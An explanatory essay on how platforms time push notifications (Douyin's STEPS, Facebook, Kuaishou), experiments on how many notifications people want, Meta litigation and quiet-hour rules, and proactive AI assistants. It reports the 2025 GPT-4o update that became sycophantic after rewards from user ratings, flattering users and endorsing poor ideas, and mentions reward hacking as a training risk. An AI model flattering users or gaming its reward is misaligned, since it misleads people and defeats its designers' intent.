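Twitter's filter decided whether to send a notification or hold it back, but it made those decisions on a fixed schedule. Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance have built STEPS, a system for the Chinese video app Douyin that also sets the time of its next decision. It replaced a system that planned each user's notifications before the day began.

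### Planning a day ahead

Facebook presented a system of this older type in 2021. *Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control* describes how a model trained with RL chose, a day ahead, how many promotional notifications to schedule for each user. It picked one of six frequencies, and other software chose the content. The reward for a day was

*R* = *m* − *εf*,

where *m* combines two measures of engagement, *f* is the number of notifications and *ε* is a small charge for each one. The charge resembles LinkedIn's volume penalty, but Facebook introduced it to save computing resources, not to spare users. The engineers settled on its size through A/B tests and discussions with product managers. When they tried leaving it out, engagement per notification fell and they stopped the test early.

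Taking the future into account made Twitter's policy more cautious, but Facebook's engineers hoped it could also make a policy more persistent. They give the example of an inactive user whom simpler methods would never notify, but who might become a regular user after several waves of notifications.

The model did not control the total number of notifications, which drifted by 10% to 20% when left uncorrected, enough to set off alerts in other systems. Each product team therefore set a target volume, and a controller met it by adjusting how much of the possible gain to pursue for each user. Suppose the model predicts a long-term value of 10.0 from one notification a day, 10.6 from two, 10.9 from three and 11.0 from four. The possible gain is 1.0, the difference between the best and worst options. The user gets four notifications if the controller pursues all of that gain, three if it pursues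 90%, and two if it pursues 60%.

Facebook tested the system on five types of notification, with about 50 million users for each. Compared with the hand-written rules, volume fell by 5% to 7.6% for three types and rose by 0.9% and 6.3% for the other two. Engagement rose by 6.6% to 17.2% for four types and did not change for the fifth. Because people chose the volume targets, these figures can't show whether the learning itself favoured more notifications or fewer.

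Kuaishou also fixes the number of notifications first. *TIM* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) starts from a daily quota for each user and spreads it over the day in proportion to the predicted click rate. With a quota of six and predicted click rates of 2% in the morning, 4% in the afternoon and 6% in the evening, a user gets one, two and three notifications in those periods. Compared with even spacing, this raised daily users by 0.1% with almost no change in the number of notifications sent. The rate at which people switched notifications off was 0.448% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

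To plan Douyin's notifications in advance, Li, Zhang and colleagues used a randomized trial with 20.59 million users, some of whom received no notifications (*User Activity Modeling under Inflated Distribution*, 2026). They trained a model to predict how different notification frequencies would change the number of days each person used the app over two weeks. In a test of an improved model, the total number of notifications was the same after ten days, but inactive users got 12.9% more and daily users got 0.6% fewer. By contrast, Pinterest's system sent fewer notifications to people who had almost stopped visiting.

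### Choosing when to decide again

A plan made the night before can't account for a user who has already spent the morning on Douyin. The usual alternative is to check at fixed intervals, as LinkedIn and the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw do. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw's software prompts the model every 30 minutes by default to look for anything that needs attention, and suppresses the reply if there is nothing. Checking often enough to catch good moments uses a lot of computing power.

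STEPS uses an idea from control engineering. *Wireless Network Design for Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes event-triggered controllers, which continuously monitor for a condition, from self-triggered ones, which calculate when they next need to act. A self-triggered heating system might predict that a room will stay warm for 40 minutes and wait that long before measuring the temperature again.

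Zhang and colleagues divide the work among three models, which they call agents:

- The planning agent chooses how long to wait before the next check, up to 24 hours.
- When that time comes, the filtering agent discards the request if a notification is unlikely to be worthwhile.
- If the request survives, the software ranks the available content and the execution agent decides whether to send a notification.

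The planning agent then sets the time of the next check. Events such as a livestream by someone the user follows can also trigger a check before then.

The planning agent chooses a wait by estimating the chance that the wait should be longer than each of 100 boundaries. It multiplies each chance by the gap from the previous boundary, starting from zero, and adds the results. With three boundaries at 1, 3 and 8 hours, and chances of 90%, 50% and 20%, the wait would be 1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.9 hours. The real boundaries are closest together where the training data contain the most examples, mainly at short waits. An error of half an hour matters much more when the right wait is ten minutes than when it is ten hours.

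The filtering agent is a small network that imitates the execution agent's decisions without using any information about the content. The execution stage, which includes ranking the content, uses about 58 times as much computing per request as filtering does. Filtering first saves computing, but the drawback for users is that the filter can discard a request prompted by a friend's new video before any model has assessed the video.

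### An adjustable weight on annoyance

The planning and execution agents are both Decision Transformers, like LinkedIn's newest system, so engineers tell them what level of reward to aim for. From any moment in the day, the reward is the sum of

*r*⁺ − *λr*⁻

over the decisions that remain. Here *r*⁺ is 1 when the user becomes active, counted once a day, *r*⁻ records harm, meaning that the user disables notifications, and *λ* is the weight on that harm.

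Engineers normally fix such a weight before training. Zhang and colleagues drew *λ* at random between 0 and 1 during training and gave it to the models as an input, so the same models work with any value in that range. Operators can change *λ* while the system is running, which Zhang and colleagues say allows "dynamic adjustments of business objectives". *λ* is a business setting, like the weight Twitter put on keeping users reachable.

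Suppose a notification would raise the chance that someone uses Douyin today by 0.4 percentage points and the chance that they disable notifications by 0.5 points. With *λ* at 0.5, sending is worth 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 points, so the system should send it. With *λ* at 1, sending is worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 points, so the system should not send it.

Zhang and colleagues say they define the negative reward in the same way as the positive one, which suggests that disabling notifications counts as 1 before it is weighted by *λ*. If so, even at the highest *λ*, losing a user's permission counts as no worse than losing one active day, although Douyin might be unable to notify that person for months. Any notification more likely to bring the user in than to make them disable notifications would then be worth sending. Pinterest's model better accounted for the long-term loss by estimating how active people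 would be after unsubscribing.

The operators' second control is the level of reward they request. The planning agent waits about 1.8 times as long when they request a reward of 0 as when they request 1, so requesting a higher reward makes the system check more often. The paper doesn't report the value of *λ* that Douyin uses or test results for different values.

### More activity, fewer opt-outs and no count of notifications

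ByteDance tested STEPS on randomly assigned devices for 14 days. All changes below are relative to the system that planned a day ahead, and the last three rows show how much each agent contributed.

| System or part | Active days | Users disabling notifications | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-interval checks | −0.0670% | +0.0205% | +6.548% |
| STEPS | +0.2843% | −1.9089% | −79.42% |
| Planning agent | +0.1808% | −0.9781% | −4.54% |
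| Execution agent | +0.1035% | −0.6843% | Not reported |
| Filtering agent | Not reported | −0.2465% | −74.88% |

About 1.9% fewer people disabled notifications than under the old system. The planning agent accounts for roughly half of that improvement and nearly two-thirds of the extra activity, so choosing better moments to decide seems to have helped both Douyin and its users. The filter accounts for nearly all the computing saved.

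The fixed-interval system used the LinkedIn method of Ocejo and colleagues. To make the comparison fair, the engineers set the interval so that this system used about as much computing as the old one. The fixed-interval system may therefore have done poorly because it couldn't check often enough, not because its decisions were worse.

Zhang and colleagues do not report the total number of notifications, which could have risen or fallen because STEPS, unlike the old system, does not work within a fixed budget. The planning agent lengthened the median gap between notifications by 25.6% and reduced the share of gaps under 20 minutes by 35.93%, which suggests fewer notifications for people who had been getting them in bursts. But it also raised the share of requests that passed the filter by 12.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain in activity mainly to getting more deliverable requests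 from the same amount of computing, which suggests more notifications. STEPS therefore can't be counted among the optimized systems that reduced volume.

Changing how the execution agent was trained had similarly mixed effects. The engineers stopped training it directly on the rewards in the log and instead used a Bellman equation, the method Twitter used to value future opens. The number of users who got no notifications in a day fell by 4.06%, while the number who got 1 to 20 rose by 20.31%. The number who got 21 to 30 fell by 6.87%, and the number who got more than 30 fell by 9.30%.

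The paper calls 1 to 20 notifications a day "moderate". If these four groups include everyone, the moderate group must have gained as many users as the other three lost combined. None of those three shrank by more than 9.30%, so together they must have been more than twice the size of the moderate group. Over two-thirds of users must have been getting either no notifications or more than 20 a day before the change, though the paper doesn't give the size of each group.

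The older training method also shows why short tests can mislead. It raised activity at first, but the gain shrank to almost nothing, while the new method's gain grew and lasted.

As the day went on, the execution agent became more likely to send notifications to frequent Douyin users who hadn't yet opened the app, especially in the evening, and less likely to send them to occasional users. This makes sense if the goal is to add active days, because a notification might still get a regular user who hasn't appeared by evening to open the app that day. The reward counts that visit as a success even if the person had decided to spend the evening away from the app.

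### Limits that the models can't change

Two hard-coded rules stop STEPS from considering another notification for a fixed period after it sends one or after the user opens Douyin unprompted. Zhang and colleagues kept these rules because STEPS has no fixed budget or delivery windows. Without them, the planning agent could choose unreasonably short waits, bombarding the user and wasting computing power.

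The quiet periods last only minutes, so they can prevent a burst but do little to limit the daily total. A ten-minute pause after each notification would still allow 144 a day. They also don't prevent notifications at night. When the engineers adjusted the filter, adding up to 20 minutes to the average time between runs of the execution agent barely reduced activity, but activity dropped sharply when the gap reached 60 minutes. They therefore kept the filter's threshold to minutes as well. Nobody asked users how long a break they wanted, so the threshold reflects how much activity Douyin was willing to lose.

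The engineers trained the planning agent without a critic, a model that estimates the value of each possible choice and steers training towards the best ones. They used one only for the execution agent's choice between sending and not sending. They found that a critic could improve performance but was harder to tune and might easily lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing what its designers intended. The risk is greater for the planning agent because many things happen between its choice of a time and the user's reaction, which makes it hard to tell whether a good result came from the choice or from luck. The paper doesn't describe an actual case of reward hacking.

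### How far the comparison with an assistant goes

STEPS resembles an assistant that decides when to act, because it chooses when to make its next decision and can then stay silent. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) found a similar arrangement in the code of open-source AI assistants and companions, where a timer or other trigger gives the model a chance to act and the model decides what to do, if anything. Some of these projects block messages in code under set conditions, as Douyin does with its quiet periods. Others just instruct the model to stay quiet, which works only if the model complies.

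*Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a chat assistant that can schedule either a message or a later decision about whether to write one. Before sending a planned message, it must check that the message still makes sense. If a user mentions an interview tomorrow and later says it has been cancelled, the assistant should drop its good-luck message. STEPS also decides afresh when the scheduled time arrives, but it relies on records of behaviour and has no conversation in which a user could explain what has changed.

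Yang's design also requires that users can cancel planned contact and that the assistant respects quiet hours and frequency limits. Douyin users can withdraw permission for notifications, but they can't ask STEPS to wait until Monday. The agents in STEPS also have much less freedom than an assistant that writes messages and carries out tasks, since they choose only how long to wait and whether to send.

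An assistant can also contact a user for reasons unrelated to how much they use it, such as a delayed flight. Douyin's system would earn no reward for a message that saves the user from opening the app.

However, more conversation and user control don't guarantee fewer interruptions. Unlike STEPS, Yang's design includes an optional limit on how long the assistant can stay silent. If the user turns it on, the assistant must send something once that time has passed and the other rules allow contact, even if it would otherwise have sent nothing.

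## How many notifications users wanted: experiments, surveys and court records

Figures from some platforms suggest that people got more notifications than they wanted. As LinkedIn sent fewer emails, complaints fell faster than the number of emails did, and Twitter users opened the extra messages from an unfiltered system about a fifth as often as the usual ones. But neither company reported asking users how many notifications they would choose. Academic researchers have asked people this, and have also changed how people's phones deliver notifications to see whether those people feel better or worse.

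### The same notifications in three batches a day

For *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues built an Android app that held notifications back and delivered them on a schedule. In March 2017 they recruited smartphone owners in India through a website for small paid tasks. After a week of normal use, they randomly assigned each person to one of four schedules for two weeks: notifications as usual, once an hour, three times a day (at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm), or never. Everyone could still open an app to look for messages. Participants answered questions about their day each evening, and the analysis covers the 237 who completed at least three-quarters of these surveys.

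The table shows average scores on a scale from 1 to 7, except for phone unlocks, which the software counted. Figures in bold differ significantly from those for people who got notifications as usual.

| Measure | As usual | Three batches a day | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt interrupted by notifications | 2.86 | **2.32** | **2.07** |
| Found it easy to concentrate | 4.55 | **5.18** | 4.83 |
| Felt productive | 4.37 | **4.94** | 4.50 |
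| Felt stressed | 2.81 | **2.42** | 2.94 |
| Felt anxious | 2.68 | 2.89 | **3.17** |
| Felt they were missing important notifications | 2.74 | **3.62** | **3.47** |
| Phone unlocks | 57.3 | **37.2** | 46.0 |

Delivering notifications in three batches a day improved most of these outcomes, although people worried more about missing something. (The paper's abstract says that productivity fell, but its results show that it rose.) Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other clear effect. Stopping notifications altogether made people more anxious without making it significantly easier to concentrate.

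The paper compares each of the three new schedules with normal delivery on 28 measures, without correcting for the number of comparisons. Chance alone would produce about four significant results in 84 comparisons, but there were 19. Any one of these could be a fluke, but it is unlikely that most are.

Batching reduces how often messages can interrupt people, but not how many they receive. Someone who normally gets 60 notifications spread over the day would still get all 60, but in three interruptions. The benefits therefore suggest that people had been distracted more than necessary and could have avoided this without losing any information.

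People on this schedule also unlocked their phones 35% less often than those who got notifications as usual, although the differences across all four groups fell just short of statistical significance. If fewer unlocks meant fewer visits to apps, a platform that judged the schedule by daily visits would have rejected it, even though the people on it felt less stressed and more productive.

Several weeks later, Fitz and colleagues asked participants how many notifications they thought they got and how many they wanted. People wanted about half as many as they thought they got, and the app's records showed that they got far more than they thought. For example, someone might think they get 40 notifications a day and want 20, but actually get 80. They may want exactly 20, or they may want half of whatever they get, which would be 40, but either number is well below 80.

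This is fairly direct evidence that people get more notifications than they endorse, though they may not have thought carefully about the number they gave in a survey. Participants also didn't report noticing the effects that appeared in their daily answers, so people may know that they want fewer interruptions without being good judges of which schedule would suit them.

### When notifications stop entirely

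For *Productive, Anxious, Lonely*, Pielot and Rello asked 30 volunteers, mostly office workers and students, to switch off notification alerts on all their devices for 24 hours. Each volunteer also spent a normal day with alerts on, and half had the normal day first. Without alerts, volunteers felt less distracted on average (1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.6 on the normal day) and more productive (3.9, compared with 3.4). But they also worried more about missing notifications (2.9, compared with 1.8) and felt less connected with friends and family. Average stress was the same on both days.

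These averages combine very different reactions. One person said, "It was amazing! I felt liberated!" Another, afraid of missing a friend's message, left the phone's screen on. Eight of the 30 said they had missed something important or urgent, such as a group chat arranging to sign a birthday postcard. Pielot and Rello had planned to switch alerts off for a week, but so many people refused to take part that they cut the study to a day. Many people evidently valued at least some of their notifications too much to risk a week without them.

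Afterwards, 22 participants said they would disable some notifications or use their phone's "do not disturb" mode more. Two years later, 13 of them said they had done so, and another four said they partly had. A change that lasts two years looks more like a considered choice than a passing reaction to the experiment. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers reminded people of their plans before asking about them, which may have encouraged some to say yes. One woman had planned to silence the WhatsApp group messages that stressed her but never did. She wrote, "Probably I got used to having stress around," but someone looking only at her phone's settings might have concluded that she was content.

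An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In 2010, Iqbal and Horvitz had 20 office workers turn off email alerts on their work computers for a week. The workers knew the alerts were disruptive but valued being kept aware of new email, and all 20 turned them back on afterwards.

A newer trial gives even less support to the idea that people would be better off without notifications. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) reports a randomized experiment with 205 people, in which one group disabled notifications for a week. That group didn't check their phones less often or spend less time on them, and they didn't feel more productive, less distracted or more in control. Checking felt less like a habit, but they were more afraid of missing out.

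These results can be reconciled with the Indian trial, where people who got no notifications also saw few benefits and became more anxious. The people who benefited in that trial got their notifications in three predictable batches a day, which *Beyond the Buzz* did not test. Evidence on batching is limited, though. *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?* describes the findings as mixed in offices, where batching usually means processing email only at set times.

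People's control over the change may also matter. Fitz and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which people silenced their own phones and became more attentive. They could turn the sound back on whenever they liked, whereas participants in the Indian trial couldn't change the app's settings. Having to open each app to check for anything urgent may have offset the gain in attention from silencing notifications.

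*Beyond the Buzz* also complicates the platforms' claim that notifications bring people back. Pinterest credited notifications with about a fifth of its daily users, yet disabling notifications didn't reduce total phone use in this trial. These findings can both be true if people who get no prompt from Pinterest pick up the phone just as often and open something else. Some of the use that one platform gains from a notification may then come from other platforms, which gives each company a reason to send more even if people's total use hardly changes.

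### Messages from people and messages from apps

Adults in one study that Pielot and Rello cite received a median of about 63 phone notifications a day. Students may get many more, since Education Week (2026) cites a 2023 report that put their median at more than 200 a day. These totals don't show how many notifications were unwanted, because they include everything from a parent's text to an advertisement.

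Most of the notifications in such counts come from messaging apps, and people value those most. Participants who spent a day without alerts complained mainly about missing messages from friends, partners and colleagues. When they later cut back on notifications, they tended to keep the ones for messages and drop the rest. One participant kept notifications for important text messages but nothing "from Facebook or other social media".

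LinkedIn, Pinterest and Twitter mostly use their policies to decide whether to send the less valued kind of notification, such as recommended posts. LinkedIn and Pinterest always let private messages through. A finding that people want half as many notifications in total could therefore mean that they want far fewer than half of the recommendations, but it doesn't have to. Suppose someone gets 60 notifications a day, 40 from people and 20 recommendations, and wants 30. Even if every app stopped sending recommendations, they would still get ten too many, perhaps from a busy group chat, so the social platforms would be responsible for only part of the excess.

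The line between the two kinds is not always clear, either. A notification that a friend has posted a story concerns a real person, but the friend didn't ask Instagram to interrupt anyone. The five-year-old pokes that Facebook emailed to Frost also came from people, but the company chose to bring them up again.

Few people make these distinctions in their settings. Pielot and Rello cite a study in which only about 10% of users changed notification settings for individual apps.

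### How more use can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model of a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side shows how a platform could misread its users even with perfect records. In the model, each item a person views while they are still interested is worth *v* to their reflective side, and the time it takes would have been worth *W* if spent elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side wants another with probability *q*, and the impulsive side continues regardless with probability *p*. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the expected number of items viewed is

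1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

where the first part counts the items the person wanted and the second counts the extra ones they were tempted into. The expected benefit is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The extra items have no value to the reflective side, so each one costs *W*. Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 1.4 and *q* is 0.8. The person wants five items, each worth 0.4 more than the time it takes:

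| Content | Wanted items | Extra items | Total viewed | Benefit to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tempting (*p* = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Tempting (*p* = 1/2) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Very tempting (*p* = 2/3) | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer (*q* = 6/7, *p* = 0) | 7 | 0 | 7 | 2.8 |

The platform records seven items in both of the last two rows, although one person benefited from the visit and the other gained nothing. If the content were any more tempting than in the third row, the person would, on reflection, expect a loss and stop visiting altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only how tempting its content is, engagement is highest where the user's benefit is zero. They also consider content that becomes more enjoyable as it becomes more tempting. The user can then gain from the change up to a point, but still gets no benefit when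 engagement is at its maximum.

This helps explain why opt-outs are such a late sign of dissatisfaction. In the model, engagement rises steadily until the person quits, so someone about to leave can look like one of the platform's most satisfied users.

Notifications could make the problem worse than the model allows. In the model, the reflective side decides whether to start a visit, so the benefit never falls below zero. A notification gives the impulsive side a chance to make that decision too. Someone like Kuldeep Patil, who clicked Facebook's messages and scrolled until he felt uncomfortable, may make visits that his reflective side would have refused.

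The model shows that people can use a platform more without benefiting more, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also assumes that people can accurately predict what they will get from a visit, and most people probably can't. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of other data could help a platform tell whether more use is a good sign. Asking users is one obvious way to get such data.

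### What Twitter users said about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares what an engagement-trained system chose for people's main Twitter feeds with what the same people said they wanted. The study covers how Twitter ranked tweets, not how it sent notifications.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 people who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

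People rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.) Among political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets it chose were also noticeably angrier. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the latest tweets in order.

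The algorithm increased use, but by participants' own account it barely improved what they saw and made the political tweets worse. A notification policy that learns from clicks could have the same fault, though the size of the effect might be quite different. A feed has to show something, so participants were choosing between tweets and didn't have the option of seeing nothing. Someone who is happy to find a tweet in a feed might still not want a notification about it.

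Asking people what they want isn't a perfect remedy either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what people said they wanted, the selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. Even so, the study shows that a company can measure the gap between what people click and what they say they want, at least for a sample of users.

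### What the cases against Meta established

Lawsuits can reveal internal records that companies don't publish. In 2023 a group of US states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook features that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers, and that it had misled the public about the risks. EPIC, a privacy organisation, reports that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, obtained through the legal process.

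A jury never decided whether those allegations were true. The trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The judge had found in June that Meta had not given parents the required notice about data it collected from children, an issue unrelated to the number of notifications. She declined to rule for either side on everything else, according to MLex's *Meta failed to give parental notice of data collection from children* (2026).

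The jury heard testimony about how Meta weighed well-being against use. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the evidence of George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on Instagram's well-being team. He had found that only about two in every 1,000 teenage users turned on "Take a Break", a feature that prompts people to pause after a long session and was off by default. Volichenko testified that Instagram considered turning it on by default but decided that this would hurt its core metrics too much. He described a lot of fear that such a change would cause large declines, which several levels of leadership would have to report upwards and explain.

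This is one former employee's account, and it concerns a break reminder, not push notifications, though it is still relevant to how the company set its defaults. Instagram turned on many types of notification by default, which encouraged use, but left people to find the reminder that would have reduced it. The low take-up doesn't show that teenagers didn't want the reminder, since most people rarely change their settings, whether to turn a feature on or off.

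Another jury, in Los Angeles, did reach a verdict, finding that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta appealed in July 2026. The verdict supports the claim that the platforms' features encouraged more use than was good for some young people, but it doesn't establish how many notifications would have been too many. In October, Meta settled with another teenage plaintiff during her trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

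The court record therefore supports the general claim about incentives better than it supports any claim about notification volume. The experiments are better evidence on volume, though none tested Meta's notifications separately.

### Quiet hours for minors

Lawmakers and courts have responded mainly by limiting when platforms may notify people under 18.

| Measure | Night | School days | Status |
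|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's settlement with the states | 10 pm to 7 am | 8 am to 3 pm, 15 August to 15 June | Took effect on 26 August 2026, with six months for product changes |
| New Mexico order against Meta | 10 pm to 7 am | 8 am to 3 pm in the school year | Judge imposed it in 2026 |
| California's SB 976 | Midnight to 6 am | 8 am to 3 pm, September to May | Federal judge blocked the notification rule in December 2024 |
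| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Midnight to 6 am | No rule | Starts 180 days after the state issues final regulations |

The settlement's notification limits apply by default, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The judge signed the settlement on the day the parties announced it, and PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that this started the six-month period Meta has to change its products. That period ends in late February 2027, but the settlement is already binding. Most of the terms last ten years. An independent auditor will check compliance, but only the participating governments and the courts can enforce the terms, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

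New Mexico did not join the settlement and won its own order. Notebookcheck reports that Meta may still send minors there messages from their contacts and genuine security or hazard alerts during the quiet hours. The settlement also exempts direct messages and account security alerts from its school-hours rule, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). These exemptions fit the experiments well, since the rules silence the notifications people value least but allow those whose absence made them anxious.

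But the settlement's published notification terms limit only when Meta can send notifications, not how many it can send. On a school day, they allow notifications from 7 to 8 am and from 3 to 10 pm, a total of eight hours. Whether teenagers get fewer depends partly on what the software does with the messages it holds back. If it discards them, the total will probably fall. If it queues them, as LinkedIn does with some of its messages, many could arrive together at 3 pm. That would resemble a batch in the Indian trial and might be an improvement, unless Meta's software kept sending notifications all evening.

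California's SB 976, passed in 2024, would have barred many platforms, those with "addictive feeds", from notifying minors during the hours in the table unless a parent agreed. The industry group NetChoice challenged the law as a violation of free speech. A judge blocked the notification rule and noted that it would stop Facebook from telling a teenager about a sports result but allow a sports site to send the same news. An appeals court ruled on other parts of the law in September 2025 and left the block in place.

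New York's law also allows parents to consent, and it covers only notifications about addictive feeds. The state's attorney general proposed the regulations in September 2025, and the ban can't begin until 180 days after they are finalized.

In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the EU's Digital Services Act through addictive design. It named push notifications alongside endless scrolling, autoplay and personalized recommendations. The Commission said that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm its users, including adults. The finding does not require TikTok to change anything, and the company can respond before the final decision. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

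## AI assistants that contact users first, and the metrics behind them

TikTok and Instagram mostly notify users about other people's posts. An AI assistant can also contact its user about work it has done itself. OpenAI released an early example, ChatGPT Pulse, in September 2025. A year later, Meta launched a personal agent called Muse, and OpenAI launched agents called Dots.

### What prompts an assistant to make contact

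ChatGPT Pulse contacted users once a day. Each night it researched topics based on a person's past chats, saved memories and feedback, and in the morning it presented the results as a set of cards, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025). Users could request topics for the next day, rate cards with a thumbs up or down, and connect their email and calendar, though these connections were off by default. The set ended with the message "That's all for today", and OpenAI said Pulse was not meant to keep people scrolling. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) reported that users received five to ten cards a day and called each one "possibly an excuse to begin a conversation".

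OpenAI fixed how often Pulse contacted users, as Duolingo did with its daily reminder, so the software could not learn to contact them more often. Pulse also produced a new set of updates every day, whether or not there was much worth reporting.

By June 2026 OpenAI was retiring Pulse in favour of scheduled tasks, which give users a regular briefing only if they ask for one. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* gives two reasons: the company had learned that proactive features work best when users can steer them, and it had seen "strong engagement with tasks" inside Pulse.

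Dots leave more to the software. Each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that between conversations, a dot reads the apps its user has connected and runs scheduled checks, using tools that can't change anything. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats an example from OpenAI's launch, in which a tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved.

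*OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a dot contacts its user only when something needs their review or attention. How often it contacts them depends on what the software counts as needing attention. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include an unexpected rise in an internet bill and a $300 price cut on a TV the user bought a few weeks earlier. Most people would probably want to hear about both, but the same rule could also allow a message about a hotel deal for a trip the user mentioned once.

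Users can write rules about what a dot may do and when it needs permission. By default it asks before sensitive actions such as changing a password or permanently deleting data. Users can also pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

Muse also continues with a task after the user closes the app, and contacts them when something changes or when it needs approval, for example to send an email. It makes unrequested suggestions too, based on details a person may have mentioned only once. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the example of turning a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list. People can choose which apps Muse uses and tell it to forget things, but Meta doesn't mention a setting for how often it makes suggestions.

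### Follow-up messages from Meta's chatbots

In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines for contractors helping to train the chatbots that people can build with Meta's AI Studio. The chatbots were to send users follow-up messages that referred to earlier conversations. In one sample, a film-themed chatbot wished the user a good day and asked whether they had found any new soundtracks.

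Meta confirmed the feature and described its limits. A chatbot could follow up only within 14 days of the user starting a conversation, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages in that time. If the user didn't answer the first follow-up, the chatbot would not send another.

According to the guidelines, the messages should provide value to users and improve re-engagement and retention. This is the clearest evidence linking these products' unprompted messages to an engagement goal. But guidelines for contractors show only what Meta wanted the messages to achieve, not that an algorithm learned when or what to write from data about who came back.

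### What the companies say they optimize

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says that spending less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it sees returning as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful, and it expects the people ChatGPT helps to keep subscribing.

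The number of people who return each day is very close to daily active users, the metric that Twitter and Pinterest tried to raise. It is a better sign of usefulness when people open ChatGPT unprompted than when the assistant can contact them, because the assistant can then cause the visits that are supposed to show its value. A morning briefing would raise the number of daily visitors even if many of them glanced at it out of habit and got nothing from it.

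OpenAI also has a measure that doesn't depend on visits. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), its LifeVal evaluation tests how well agents do everyday tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. But a dot could complete every task and still pester its user with offers to do more.

Meta says Muse is meant to help people with their goals, and it names no metric. In these accounts, neither company says that it trains Pulse, Dots or Muse to contact users at the times that most increase visits or revenue. That they do, or will, is an inference from their incentives and from what social platforms have done.

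### How user ratings made ChatGPT too agreeable

OpenAI has documented one case in which training on users' reactions went wrong. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model sycophantic, so it flattered people and endorsed poor ideas. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

In a longer account that May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

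Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a doubtful business. On a scale from 0 to 1, a frank answer scores 0.80 on the main signal and 0.60 on predicted user ratings. A flattering answer scores 0.70 and 0.90. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.72. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, also by 0.78 to 0.72. The model's training would then favour the flattering answer, even though nobody had changed their mind about which answer was better.

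The usual checks did not stop the release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to A/B tests, in which the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI later said it had changed how it uses feedback and was looking for better ways to tell whether answers prove useful over time, since people may at first like an answer that doesn't help them.

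The episode shows that ratings, like clicks, can mislead, even though people give ratings deliberately. A person might give a thumbs up to each of ten pleasant messages and, at the end of the week, wish they had received only two. The episode concerned answers to questions, so it isn't evidence that ChatGPT contacted anyone too often.

### Companion apps and the user who is trying to leave

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. De Freitas and colleagues examined how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. Although the user started the conversation, a reply to a goodbye is much like an unprompted message, because the person is about to spend their time elsewhere and the message might change that.

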